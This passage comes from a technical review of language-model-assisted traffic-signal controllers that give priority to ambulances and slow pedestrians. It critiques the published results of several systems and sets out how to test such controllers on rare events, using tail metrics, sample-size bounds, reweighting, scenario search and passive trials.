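| Predictive, moderate | DeepSeek-V3 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
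| | ChatGPT-4o | 12.4 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

With max-pressure control in heavy traffic, the full system almost eliminated the delay on the first attempt when it used DeepSeek-V3. With ChatGPT-4o, it beat the simple version only on the second attempt, after the verifier's comments on the first had been added to the database. Both attempts used the same incident, so the improvement doesn't show that the lesson would carry over to an ambulance coming from another direction. A city could still benefit from rehearsing each kind of event in a simulator and storing the lessons before the system goes live.

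An average delay of zero means none of the ten ambulances lost any time. This is surprising in heavy traffic, because a conflicting phase must stay green for at least 15 seconds once it starts. Perhaps the higher weights stayed in place between ambulances and kept their lanes almost empty. That would have delayed other traffic, but Wei and colleagues report only the ambulances' delay in this test.

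In the second test, elderly pedestrians crossed at 0.7 metres per second, about half the normal speed of 1.3. The *crossing completion rate* is the share of pedestrians who finish crossing during the green phase. Wei and colleagues don't specify in the definition which pedestrians count, but they discuss the results as rates for the elderly ones. All but one of the published percentages match a whole number of people out of 148, which fits about five simulated hours at 30 elderly pedestrians an hour.

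| Controller | Language model | No model | Simple version | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 4.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 29.7% | 16.2% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Predictive | DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 23.0% | 39.9% | 82.9% |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 18.9% | 27.7% | 86.5% | 96.6% |

If the sample was 148 people, about 44 finished crossing in time under plain max-pressure control and only 6 under the simple version with DeepSeek-V3. A three-second yellow follows the green, so a person who doesn't finish is not necessarily in front of moving traffic, but at 0.7 metres per second they can cover only about two more metres during the yellow.

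Across the two tests, the simple version did worse than using no language model in 6 of 12 comparisons. With the predictive controller in heavy traffic, it increased ambulance delay by 30%, though Wei and colleagues describe the harm to ambulances as slight. In an example with an ambulance, the simple version picked the wrong lanes and changed the weights too little. Because phases compete for green time, extra weight on the wrong lanes takes time from the lanes that need it. In the pedestrian test, a model might also treat the person as an obstruction and lower the weight of the adjacent traffic, which would shorten the green that the person needs.

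The large gap between the simple and full versions doesn't show how much the reasoning steps contribute, because the full version adds those steps, the database and the verifier all at once. Wei and colleagues used an intermediate version for crashes and roadworks, but not in these two tests.

A lane weight is also an awkward way to protect a pedestrian. It makes a longer green more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and even the best result left about 2 of 148 people without enough time to cross. If the road's eight lanes are each 3.2 metres wide, a person walking at 0.7 metres per second needs 37 seconds to cross. The minimum green in the test was 30 seconds and the maximum was 45. Raising the minimum to 37 seconds whenever a slow pedestrian is waiting would give enough time to anyone who sets off promptly, without a language model choosing weights, though the system would still need a way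 to detect the pedestrian.

### Past emergencies as advice

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes REG-TSC, which uses past cases to guide a language model that picks the phase itself. The system is built on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. In normal traffic, the model gives a phase and a short explanation. It reasons at greater length only if an emergency vehicle is at the junction or has a planned route through it.

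The system starts with a set of past emergencies, each with the traffic before and after and the signal phase that an expert chose. A second language model reviews these cases and condenses them into short pieces of advice, each consisting of a situation, an action and the intended effect. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the system retrieves the most relevant piece. In the published example, cars are queuing in the vehicle's lane, and the advice is to give that lane a green light promptly.

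The model also receives the vehicle's route, position and speed. In the example, an ambulance is 276.8 metres from the stop line and travelling at 17.4 metres per second, so the model calculates that it will arrive in 15.9 seconds. It compares the phases and chooses the one that clears the ambulance's lane.

Training has two stages. The model first imitates successful answers from a larger model, GPT-4o mini. It then controls simulated junctions and learns to repeat its own answers in proportion to the reward they earned, with extra practice on the types of junction where it does badly. The reward is

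$$r = 5\,\frac{Q_t - Q_{t+1}}{Q_{t+1}} + \frac{5 - W}{W + 1}$$

where $Q_t$ and $Q_{t+1}$ are the queue lengths before and after the phase, and $W$ is the emergency vehicle's wait during it, in seconds. With no wait, the second term is 5, and with a 5-second wait it is 0. It then levels off, at −0.45 for 10 seconds and −0.81 for 30. The formula therefore strongly rewards letting the vehicle through at once but barely distinguishes a bad delay from a very bad one. Shortening a queue from 12 cars to 10 earns a full point, which outweighs making an ambulance wait 30 seconds instead of 10.

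Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated networks based on parts of Jinan, Hangzhou and Yizhuang (Beijing), each at two traffic levels, with six emergency vehicles per run. The table shows the emergency vehicles' average waits in seconds.

| Network | Junctions | REG-TSC | Without emergency reasoning | Without second training stage | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, lighter | 17 | 11.8 | 29.5 | 62.5 | 103.3 |
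| Jinan, heavier | 17 | 54.5 | 63.2 | 133.3 | 81.3 |
| Hangzhou, lighter | 19 | 28.8 | 110.8 | 93.0 | 81.3 |
| Hangzhou, heavier | 19 | 129.7 | 149.8 | 225.8 | 111.2 |
| Yizhuang, lighter | 177 | 127.5 | 146.2 | 252.3 | 118.0 |
| Yizhuang, heavier | 177 | 132.2 | 180.8 | 184.7 | 224.2 |

Emergency vehicles had the shortest wait under REG-TSC in four of the six half-hour simulations. The main reported result, an 83% reduction in their wait, is an average that includes comparisons with some very weak methods. For example, under AttendLight, a learned controller, emergency vehicles waited more than 1,000 seconds in four of the simulations.

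Nearly all the published waiting times equal a whole number of seconds divided by six, so each probably comes from a single run. If so, one vehicle stuck for an extra 110 seconds would account for REG-TSC's worse result in heavier Hangzhou traffic. In another test, with 20 emergency vehicles in lighter Jinan traffic, the median trip took about 180 seconds under REG-TSC and about 260 under GPT-4o mini.

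Advice from past cases can't make up for a lack of training. On five of the six networks, removing the second training stage did more harm than removing the emergency reasoning. Emergency vehicles waited between 168 and 615 seconds under an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, even with the same advice and reasoning steps.

The benefit of the advice itself is uncertain. The version without emergency reasoning apparently loses the vehicle's route, position and speed as well as the retrieved case, and the missing vehicle data alone may explain its longer waits. The standing instructions already state that emergency vehicles have the highest priority, so the retrieved advice in the published example adds little. A fair test would keep the vehicle's data and remove only the past cases.

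### Instructions to a trained policy

In *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), a learned controller chooses the phase, but people can tell it about emergencies in ordinary language. A language model, LLaMA-2-7B, converts an instruction such as "Ambulance approaching from North and going toward South" into 16 numbers, one for each combination of four approaches and four exits (U-turns included). The ambulance's movement gets a 1 and the rest get a 0. If the instruction names only an approach, all four movements from it get a 1, and if it names only an exit, all four movements to it get a 1.

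These numbers become part of the policy's state, along with the pressure on each movement, the longest wait on each approach and the previous phase. The policy chooses one of eight phases, each serving four movements. Its reward covers emergency priority, waiting times, queues and two measures of how smoothly the phases follow each other. For a given phase, the emergency part is the negative of

$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{16} (p_k - \theta_k)^2$$

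where $p_k$ is 1 if the phase serves movement $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the number from the instruction. In other words, $m$ counts the mismatches between the two lists.

This formula gives precise instructions less weight than vague ones. If the instruction names a single movement, a phase that serves it has three mismatches and any other phase has five. If it names only the approach, the phase for that approach has no mismatches and a phase for the cross street has eight. If it names only the exit, every phase has six, because each of the eight phases serves exactly one movement to each exit. The emergency reward is then the same for every phase.

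The balance between the objectives matters a great deal. Payra and colleagues trained versions with different weights. The table gives each version's emergency weight, as a share of the total weight, and its average waits in seconds.

| Version | Emergency weight | Emergency vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency objective | 0 | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| All objectives equal | 0.20 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
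| Emergencies and queues | 0.35 | 24.1 | 74.0 |
| Emergencies and fairness | 0.35 | 19.9 | 75.9 |
| Main version | 0.40 | 23.5 | 77.5 |
| Emergencies first | 0.50 | 18.2 | 79.2 |

With a weight of 0.20 on the emergency-vehicle objective, the policy did no better for emergency vehicles than one without that objective. At 0.35, it cut their wait by about two-thirds. If a designer weighted every objective equally, the controller would accept instructions about ambulances but, on average, would not help them.

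An operator can't correct this by giving a more forceful instruction, because the weights are fixed in training and the 16 numbers don't encode urgency. A cardiac arrest and a routine transfer on the same route produce the same input. With the Decision Transformer described earlier, a dispatcher can distinguish the two by setting a different target for each call.

Emergency vehicles waited 91.2 seconds under fixed-time control and 23.5 seconds under SIGMA. They waited 29.6 seconds under a deep Q-network, a simpler learned controller that received the same 16 numbers. Most of the improvement over fixed-time control therefore comes from having the information and a reward for using it.

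If the language model is unavailable, SIGMA sets all 16 numbers to zero and continues with ordinary traffic control. The average emergency wait is then 72.4 seconds. When the model fails in 10% of simulated episodes, the average is 28.4 seconds, which is the weighted average of the waits with and without the model. Readers can't tell from this figure that one ambulance in ten gets no priority.

Payra and colleagues also report that 99.2% of emergency vehicles waited less than a minute under SIGMA, compared with 84.7% without the language model. They describe the sample as 50 vehicles, but any share of 50 is a multiple of 2%, so either the sample size or the percentages are wrong. The emergencies came from a list of 40 prepared scenarios in artificial traffic. Payra and colleagues left emergency vehicles out of their simulations of four real junctions in Kolkata.

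### When the description is wrong

None of the three systems detects an emergency on its own. They differ in what must be prepared in advance and what must be supplied when the emergency occurs.

| | Virtual traffic police | REG-TSC | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What picks the phase | Max-pressure or predictive controller | Language model | Learned controller |
| Prepared beforehand | Engineers' reports, and a controller with adjustable lane values | Past cases with experts' choices, and training with rewards | Training with the emergency input and reward |
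| Needed at the time | Time, place and type of event | The vehicle's route, position and speed | The vehicle's approach, preferably with its exit |
| Source in the tests | Prepared description | Simulator | Prepared scenarios |

The virtual traffic police can handle the widest range of events, since its input can describe anything that affects a lane's capacity or priority. Wei and colleagues suggest the descriptions could come from vision-language models analysing traffic camera footage, or from drivers who report incidents through map apps. A driver's report may be good enough for roadworks that last all day, but it would usually come too late for an ambulance, which covers 450 metres in half a minute at 15 metres per second.

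A wrong description can be worse than none. Suppose an ambulance is on the west approach, where the pressure is 5, while the north approach has a pressure of 12. The model multiplies the weight of the ambulance's lanes by five, so west gets the green with a weighted pressure of 25 against 12. If the description names the north approach by mistake, north gets the green with 60 against 5. Without a description, west would get its turn once north's pressure fell below 5, but with the wrong one, north's pressure must fall below 1, unless its phase reaches the maximum green first.

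The verifier wouldn't catch this mistake, because it checks the settings against the same description. If the system then stored the case as a success, the advice to raise the weight of an ambulance's lanes would be correct, but the record wouldn't show that the ambulance had been somewhere else.

In SIGMA, a likely mistake for the language model is to confuse where a vehicle comes from with where it is going. A northbound ambulance arrives on the south approach. If the language model marks the movement from north to south, the policy may choose the phase that serves through traffic in both directions, which still gives the ambulance a green light. Or it may choose the phase that serves only the north approach, which matches the mistaken instruction equally well but gives the ambulance a red light. Payra and colleagues compared seven small language models on 200 written instructions and picked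 the one that most often produced exactly the right numbers. They tested the controller without the language model, but not with wrong numbers from it.

Ambulances may not need a language model for this step. Payra and colleagues point out that any program that can produce the 16 numbers could replace the model. A dispatch system that tracks the vehicle's position and route could fill in the numbers directly and avoid any confusion over the word "northbound". Language models are more useful for events that people report in their own words, such as a crash or a burst water main.

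A correct description can also become out of date. In the virtual traffic police procedure, each setting stays in force until the next update, so a lane marked as blocked keeps a weight of zero until the system receives a report that it has reopened. If that lane has a phase to itself, max-pressure control may give it no green until then. If it shares a phase with other lanes, ordinary detectors could reveal the error by counting cars leaving the supposedly closed lane, but neither the language model nor the verifier receives those counts. A simple safeguard would be to give every setting an expiry time, perhaps a minute for an ambulance and an hour for a crash, after which the lane returns to its normal value unless a new report arrives.

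## How to test a controller on events that seldom happen

Mistakes like these seldom show up in a test that includes six ambulances and reports their average wait. A controller that fails one ambulance in three would still have a 9% chance of failing none of the six. A useful test needs measures besides the average wait, many more emergency vehicles, and a comparison with the preemption that cities already use.

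### Why averages hide failures

Wang and colleagues counted 13,445 vehicles in half an hour at the Songdo junction, 22 of them emergency vehicles. If a controller had made each of those 22 wait an extra minute, the average wait for all traffic would have risen by 22 × 60 / 13,445, or about 0.1 seconds. VLMLight's average wait there has a margin of error of 1.7 seconds, so the change would be too small to detect.

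The average wait for all vehicles can fall when emergency priority fails, so a city that monitored only that average would mistake the failure for an improvement. When Payra and colleagues ran SIGMA without its language model, emergency vehicles' average wait roughly tripled. But the average wait for all vehicles fell from 77.5 seconds to 74.9, and more vehicles got through the junction.

An average over emergency vehicles alone is better, but it can still hide a few very long waits. Without SIGMA's language model, 84.7% of emergency vehicles waited less than a minute, but the average wait was 72.4 seconds, so the other 15.3% must have waited at least 141 seconds on average. The exact figures are doubtful because they don't fit a sample of 50, but a controller could easily produce this pattern, which harms the patients in the slowest ambulances.

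### What to measure

Waiting time can be misleading. Wang and colleagues count a vehicle as waiting only if it moves slower than 0.1 metres per second, so an ambulance that crawls through a queue at walking pace has a waiting time of zero. A better measure is delay, which is the actual travel time minus the time the same trip would take on an empty road with green lights.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
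|---|---|
| Longest delays | The 95th-percentile delay and the worst delay among emergency vehicles |
| Missed events | The share of emergency vehicles that the system doesn't detect, or detects too late to change the signal |
| False alarms | Interruptions per day with no emergency vehicle on an urgent call |
| Cost to other traffic | Extra vehicle-seconds of delay per emergency vehicle |
| Recovery time | Time from the emergency vehicle's departure until queues return to what they would have been without it |

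The last two measures require a pair of runs with identical traffic, one with the emergency vehicle and one without.

Delay to other traffic has to be measured per emergency vehicle because tests contain so many of them. Six in ten minutes is equivalent to 864 a day, about 74 times the rate at the busiest Route 1 junction. In Pang and colleagues' test of ReasonLight, adding five emergency vehicles raised other traffic's average wait from 11.05 to 13.10 seconds. If about 2,900 vehicles passed, a third of the half-hour count at that junction, each emergency vehicle added roughly 1,200 vehicle-seconds of delay. At 11.6 emergency vehicles a day, the total would be about four vehicle-hours.

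Measuring misses and false alarms separately shows engineers what to fix. Wang and colleagues attribute the longer trips under a smaller vision-language model to both kinds of error, but they don't count how many of each occurred.

### How many passages a test needs

The first step is to define a failure, such as an emergency vehicle that loses more than 20 seconds at the junction. If each passage independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ passages is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

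$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Passages without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passages fail takes about 3,000 passages without a failure. If one fails, the test needs about 4,700 passages in total.

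Estimating the 95th percentile of delay also requires a reasonably large sample. In a test with $n$ vehicles, the chance that the longest delay exceeds the true 95th percentile is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is only 26% for six vehicles and reaches 95% at 59.

Wang and colleagues tested VLMLight on the last ten minutes of each half-hour recording but don't state how many emergency vehicles appeared in that time. Readers can estimate the number from the decimals in the average waits. If the simulator counts waiting in whole seconds, an average over six vehicles must be a multiple of one-sixth of a second. The averages at Yau Ma Tei include 53.17, 30.83, 8.83 and 2.17 seconds, which are 319, 185, 53 and 13 seconds divided by six and rounded, so there were probably six vehicles. At Massy, averages such as 27.80 and 22.40 seconds suggest five vehicles, and several of the Songdo averages fit eight.

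Pang and colleagues probably used six emergency vehicles at Yau Ma Tei as well, because when they tested ReasonLight with different sets of instructions, all the averages for emergency vehicles were multiples of one-sixth. With an average wait of 1.50 seconds under ReasonLight, six vehicles would have waited nine seconds in total. If ReasonLight had missed one and made it wait a minute longer, the average would have been 11.5 seconds, not far below the 13.2 seconds under the policy alone.

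The other two studies do only slightly better. Li and colleagues' main results for REG-TSC rest on six emergency vehicles per run. They show the spread of emergency travel times, rather than just the average, only for an additional test with 20 emergency vehicles. Their hardest test, with 10,500 vehicles on a network that REG-TSC had not trained on, included no emergency vehicles. Payra and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes but gave each one only a 1 in 20 chance of an emergency, so they had about 50 emergency vehicle passages. With an emergency in every episode, they would have had 1,000.

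Those 1,000 passages would not all be independent, because the emergencies come from a list of 40 scenarios. Repeats of similar cases reduce the effective sample size to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of times each case occurs and $\rho$ is the correlation between its outcomes. With 25 repeats of each scenario and a modest correlation of 0.2, 1,000 passages provide as much information as 172 independent ones. Varying the traffic, the arrival time and the approach is therefore worth more than running the same few cases again.

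Large tests are practical in simulation. ReasonLight takes 4 seconds per decision. If it makes a decision every five seconds and each passage lasts two minutes, 3,000 passages take about 80 hours of computing, plus the time to draw the images. The same number would take 259 days to occur at the busiest Route 1 junction.

The same formula applies to false alarms. Ten minutes of ordinary traffic contain 120 five-second decisions. If none of them produces a false alarm, the rate could still be 2.5% per decision, or about 430 false alarms a day. To show that a system produces fewer than one a day, a test must run for about three full days without a false alarm.

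### A fair comparison

Wang and colleagues compared VLMLight with three traditional controllers, five learned ones and a vision-language model alone. Pang and colleagues used a similar list for ReasonLight. *iLLM-TSC* includes EMVLight, whose reward covers emergency vehicles, in its comparison. None of the three papers includes conventional preemption as a baseline, so most of their reported gains are over controllers that ignore ambulances.

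REG-TSC and SIGMA have the same gap. Li and colleagues compared REG-TSC only with learned controllers and other language models. The deep Q-network that SIGMA was compared with did receive the same emergency information. But the actuated controller in that study had a minimum green of 30 seconds, which made it slow to respond even to ordinary traffic. The US timing manual considers 7 to 15 seconds typical.

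Simple preemption might do very well in these simulations. A vehicle travelling at 13.9 metres per second, the speed limit in VLMLight's simulator, takes 13 seconds to reach the stop line after requesting a green from 181 metres away. That is enough time to end a conflicting green, even one that has just begun, so an emergency vehicle with no queue ahead of it would always arrive at a green light. VLMLight's average wait of 2.2 seconds at Yau Ma Tei may be no better than simple preemption could achieve.

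The choice of preemption rule matters too, since the Decision Transformer gained much less over greedy preemption than over fixed-time control with preemption. A fair test would include at least these four controllers:

| Controller | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| The city's signal plan with its current preemption | The gain over existing practice |
| The learned controller with the same preemption | The benefit of learning for ordinary traffic |
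| The learned controller with a one-line priority rule, given the same event information as the new system | The benefit of having the information |
| The new system | The benefit of the language or vision model's reasoning |

All four should face the same vehicles and obey the same minimum greens and clearance intervals, which the Decision Transformer study left out. Simulated traffic should also keep moving while a model computes its answer. Li and colleagues report an average of 4.07 seconds per step for REG-TSC, and Payra and colleagues measured about 1.18 seconds for SIGMA's language model.

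Using identical traffic also makes a test more precise. Suppose emergency delays have a standard deviation of 15 seconds under each of two controllers, and each controller handles 50 passages. If the controllers are tested on separate traffic, the difference between their average delays has a standard error of 3.0 seconds. If they handle the same 50 passages, and the delays under the two controllers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 1.3 seconds. A test with separate traffic would need five times as many passages to be as precise.

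### What simulators leave out

VLMLight's simulator has no pedestrians, so a green light that would send a fire engine towards people on a crossing counts as a success. A city can test the effects of weather and lighting without simulating traffic, by collecting images from its own cameras and counting misses separately for daylight, darkness, rain and partly hidden vehicles. The sample-size formula applies to each condition separately, because a thousand daytime images show little about how the model performs at night.

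Simulators also differ in how drivers react to a siren. In EMVLight's model, drivers make room whenever there is enough space. In the instructions to REG-TSC's language model, an emergency vehicle must queue like everyone else and can't move until the vehicles ahead have left. Real streets are somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues describe *domain randomisation*, which varies a simulator's settings at random in training so that a policy doesn't depend on any single version. A test could also randomise the share of drivers who pull over and how quickly they react. If a controller beats preemption under only one assumption about drivers, the result is too fragile to rely on.

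Chen and colleagues also note that most simulations give all cars the same size and the same speed on an open road. A fire engine is longer than a car and takes more time to clear the junction. At 30 mph, a 40-foot fire engine needs almost half a second more than the 20-foot vehicle assumed in the timing formula.

A test also needs some emergency vehicles with their warning lights off, to check for false requests for priority. VLMLight prompts its vision-language model to identify ambulances, police cars and fire engines, but not to determine whether they are on an urgent call, so a patrol car on its rounds or an ambulance returning to its station could get priority.

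The test also needs cases where emergency vehicles arrive at a junction at nearly the same time. At 11.6 independent arrivals a day, the chance that another vehicle arrives within 20 seconds of a given one is about 0.5%. A test with 3,000 randomly timed passages would include only about 16 such cases, and in some of them both vehicles would use the same phase. Fire engines that travel together make close arrivals more common, but they usually come from the same direction and don't need conflicting green phases.

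### Making rare conditions common

The oversampling and reweighting that Frank and colleagues used to evaluate policies can also make such cases common in a test. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the share of real passages that take place in the same conditions, and $q_i$ is the share of test passages in those conditions. In this made-up example, each condition makes up a third of the test.

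| Conditions | Share of real passages | Test passages | Failures | Weight per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Dry night | 9% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Night with heavy rain | 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.03 |

Without weights, the estimated failure rate would be 211 out of 3,000, or 7%, which is far too high. The weighted failures add up to 2.7 + 2.7 + 6.0 = 11.4, so the weighted estimate is 0.38%. More than half of the expected failures come from conditions that account for 1% of passages.

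A test with realistic proportions would have included only 30 passages in heavy rain at night, so its estimate of the 20% failure rate there would have had a margin of error of 14 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 passages. The larger sample improves the overall estimate much less, because that estimate still depends heavily on a single failure on a clear day and on the assumed frequency of each condition. If 2% of passages took place in heavy rain at night and 89% on clear days, the overall failure rate would be 0.58%.

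REG-TSC's extra practice on difficult junctions is also a form of oversampling. Li and colleagues draw examples from each type of junction with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\bar r_k + |\min \bar r| + 0.1}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average reward at junctions of type $k$ and $\min \bar r$ is the lowest of these averages. If three types have average rewards of −0.5, 0 and 1, they supply 81%, 14% and 5% of the examples. The method doesn't oversample emergencies. A tester could use the same formula to choose conditions, but would then have to weight the results.

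### Searching for the worst case

Random sampling is inefficient for finding a failure that requires several things to happen at once. Suppose a tester considers 32 arrival times within the signal cycle, four approaches, five queue lengths and three pedestrian situations. That makes 1,920 scenarios, and a simulator could run them all. Adding a second emergency vehicle, with 32 possible arrival times on each of the other three approaches, raises the number to 184,320. At 96 seconds of computing each, as in the ReasonLight example, running them all would take almost seven months.

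*Scenario search* runs a small selection, keeps the scenarios with the worst results, changes them slightly and repeats. The tester has to decide what counts as worst. Searching for the longest delay would mostly find hopeless cases, such as an ambulance behind a barrier. A more useful target is the extra delay compared with preemption:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \left[ D_{\text{new}}(x) - D_{\text{preempt}}(x) \right]$$

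where $x$ describes the scenario and $D$ is the emergency vehicle's delay. The search then looks for cases in which the city would have been better off with its existing system.

A search could also extend Pang and colleagues' test of a closed approach by varying which approach is closed, for how long, and when in the signal cycle the closure starts. It could add an ambulance that arrives just as the barrier goes up.

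A search is mainly useful for finding specific failures that engineers can fix. They can then rerun those scenarios after every change to the model or its instructions. The search can't provide a failure rate, because it deliberately selects bad scenarios. If it finds no failures, the controller may be safe, or the search may have looked in the wrong places.

### Running alongside the real controller

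In a *passive trial*, the new controller receives live data from a junction and records the phase it would choose, while the existing controller keeps running the signal. The new one can make mistakes without affecting anyone, and it has to cope with real rain, dirty cameras and lost messages.

Passive trials are particularly good for measuring detection. Engineers can compare the system's detections with the preemption log to count misses and false alarms. Ten junctions as busy as the busiest on Route 1 would provide 3,000 passages in 26 days, though these would not all be independent tests, since one ambulance might pass five of the junctions in the same weather. The log leaves out vehicles without a working transmitter, so engineers also need dispatch records to avoid counting correct detections of those vehicles as false alarms.

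A passive trial can also show how often the system answers too late or picks a phase that the signal can't show. But it can't measure how much delay the new controller would cause, because the traffic responds to the old one. Suppose the new controller picks the ambulance's phase, but the real signal stays red for another 15 seconds. The new controller detects the ambulance still waiting and makes the same choice three more times. The record contains four correct decisions about one ambulance, even though the first decision might have let it through. Engineers should therefore count each emergency vehicle's passage as one event, however many decisions the controller makes during it.

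The queues raise the same problem. If the old controller clears a side street every minute, its recordings won't include the long queue that the new one might have let build up there. To estimate delay, engineers can feed the recorded arrivals into a simulator and let each controller run the signal. The result again depends on how the simulated drivers behave, but engineers can check the simulator against the recordings. With the old controller running the signal, the simulator should reproduce the delays that ambulances had on the street.
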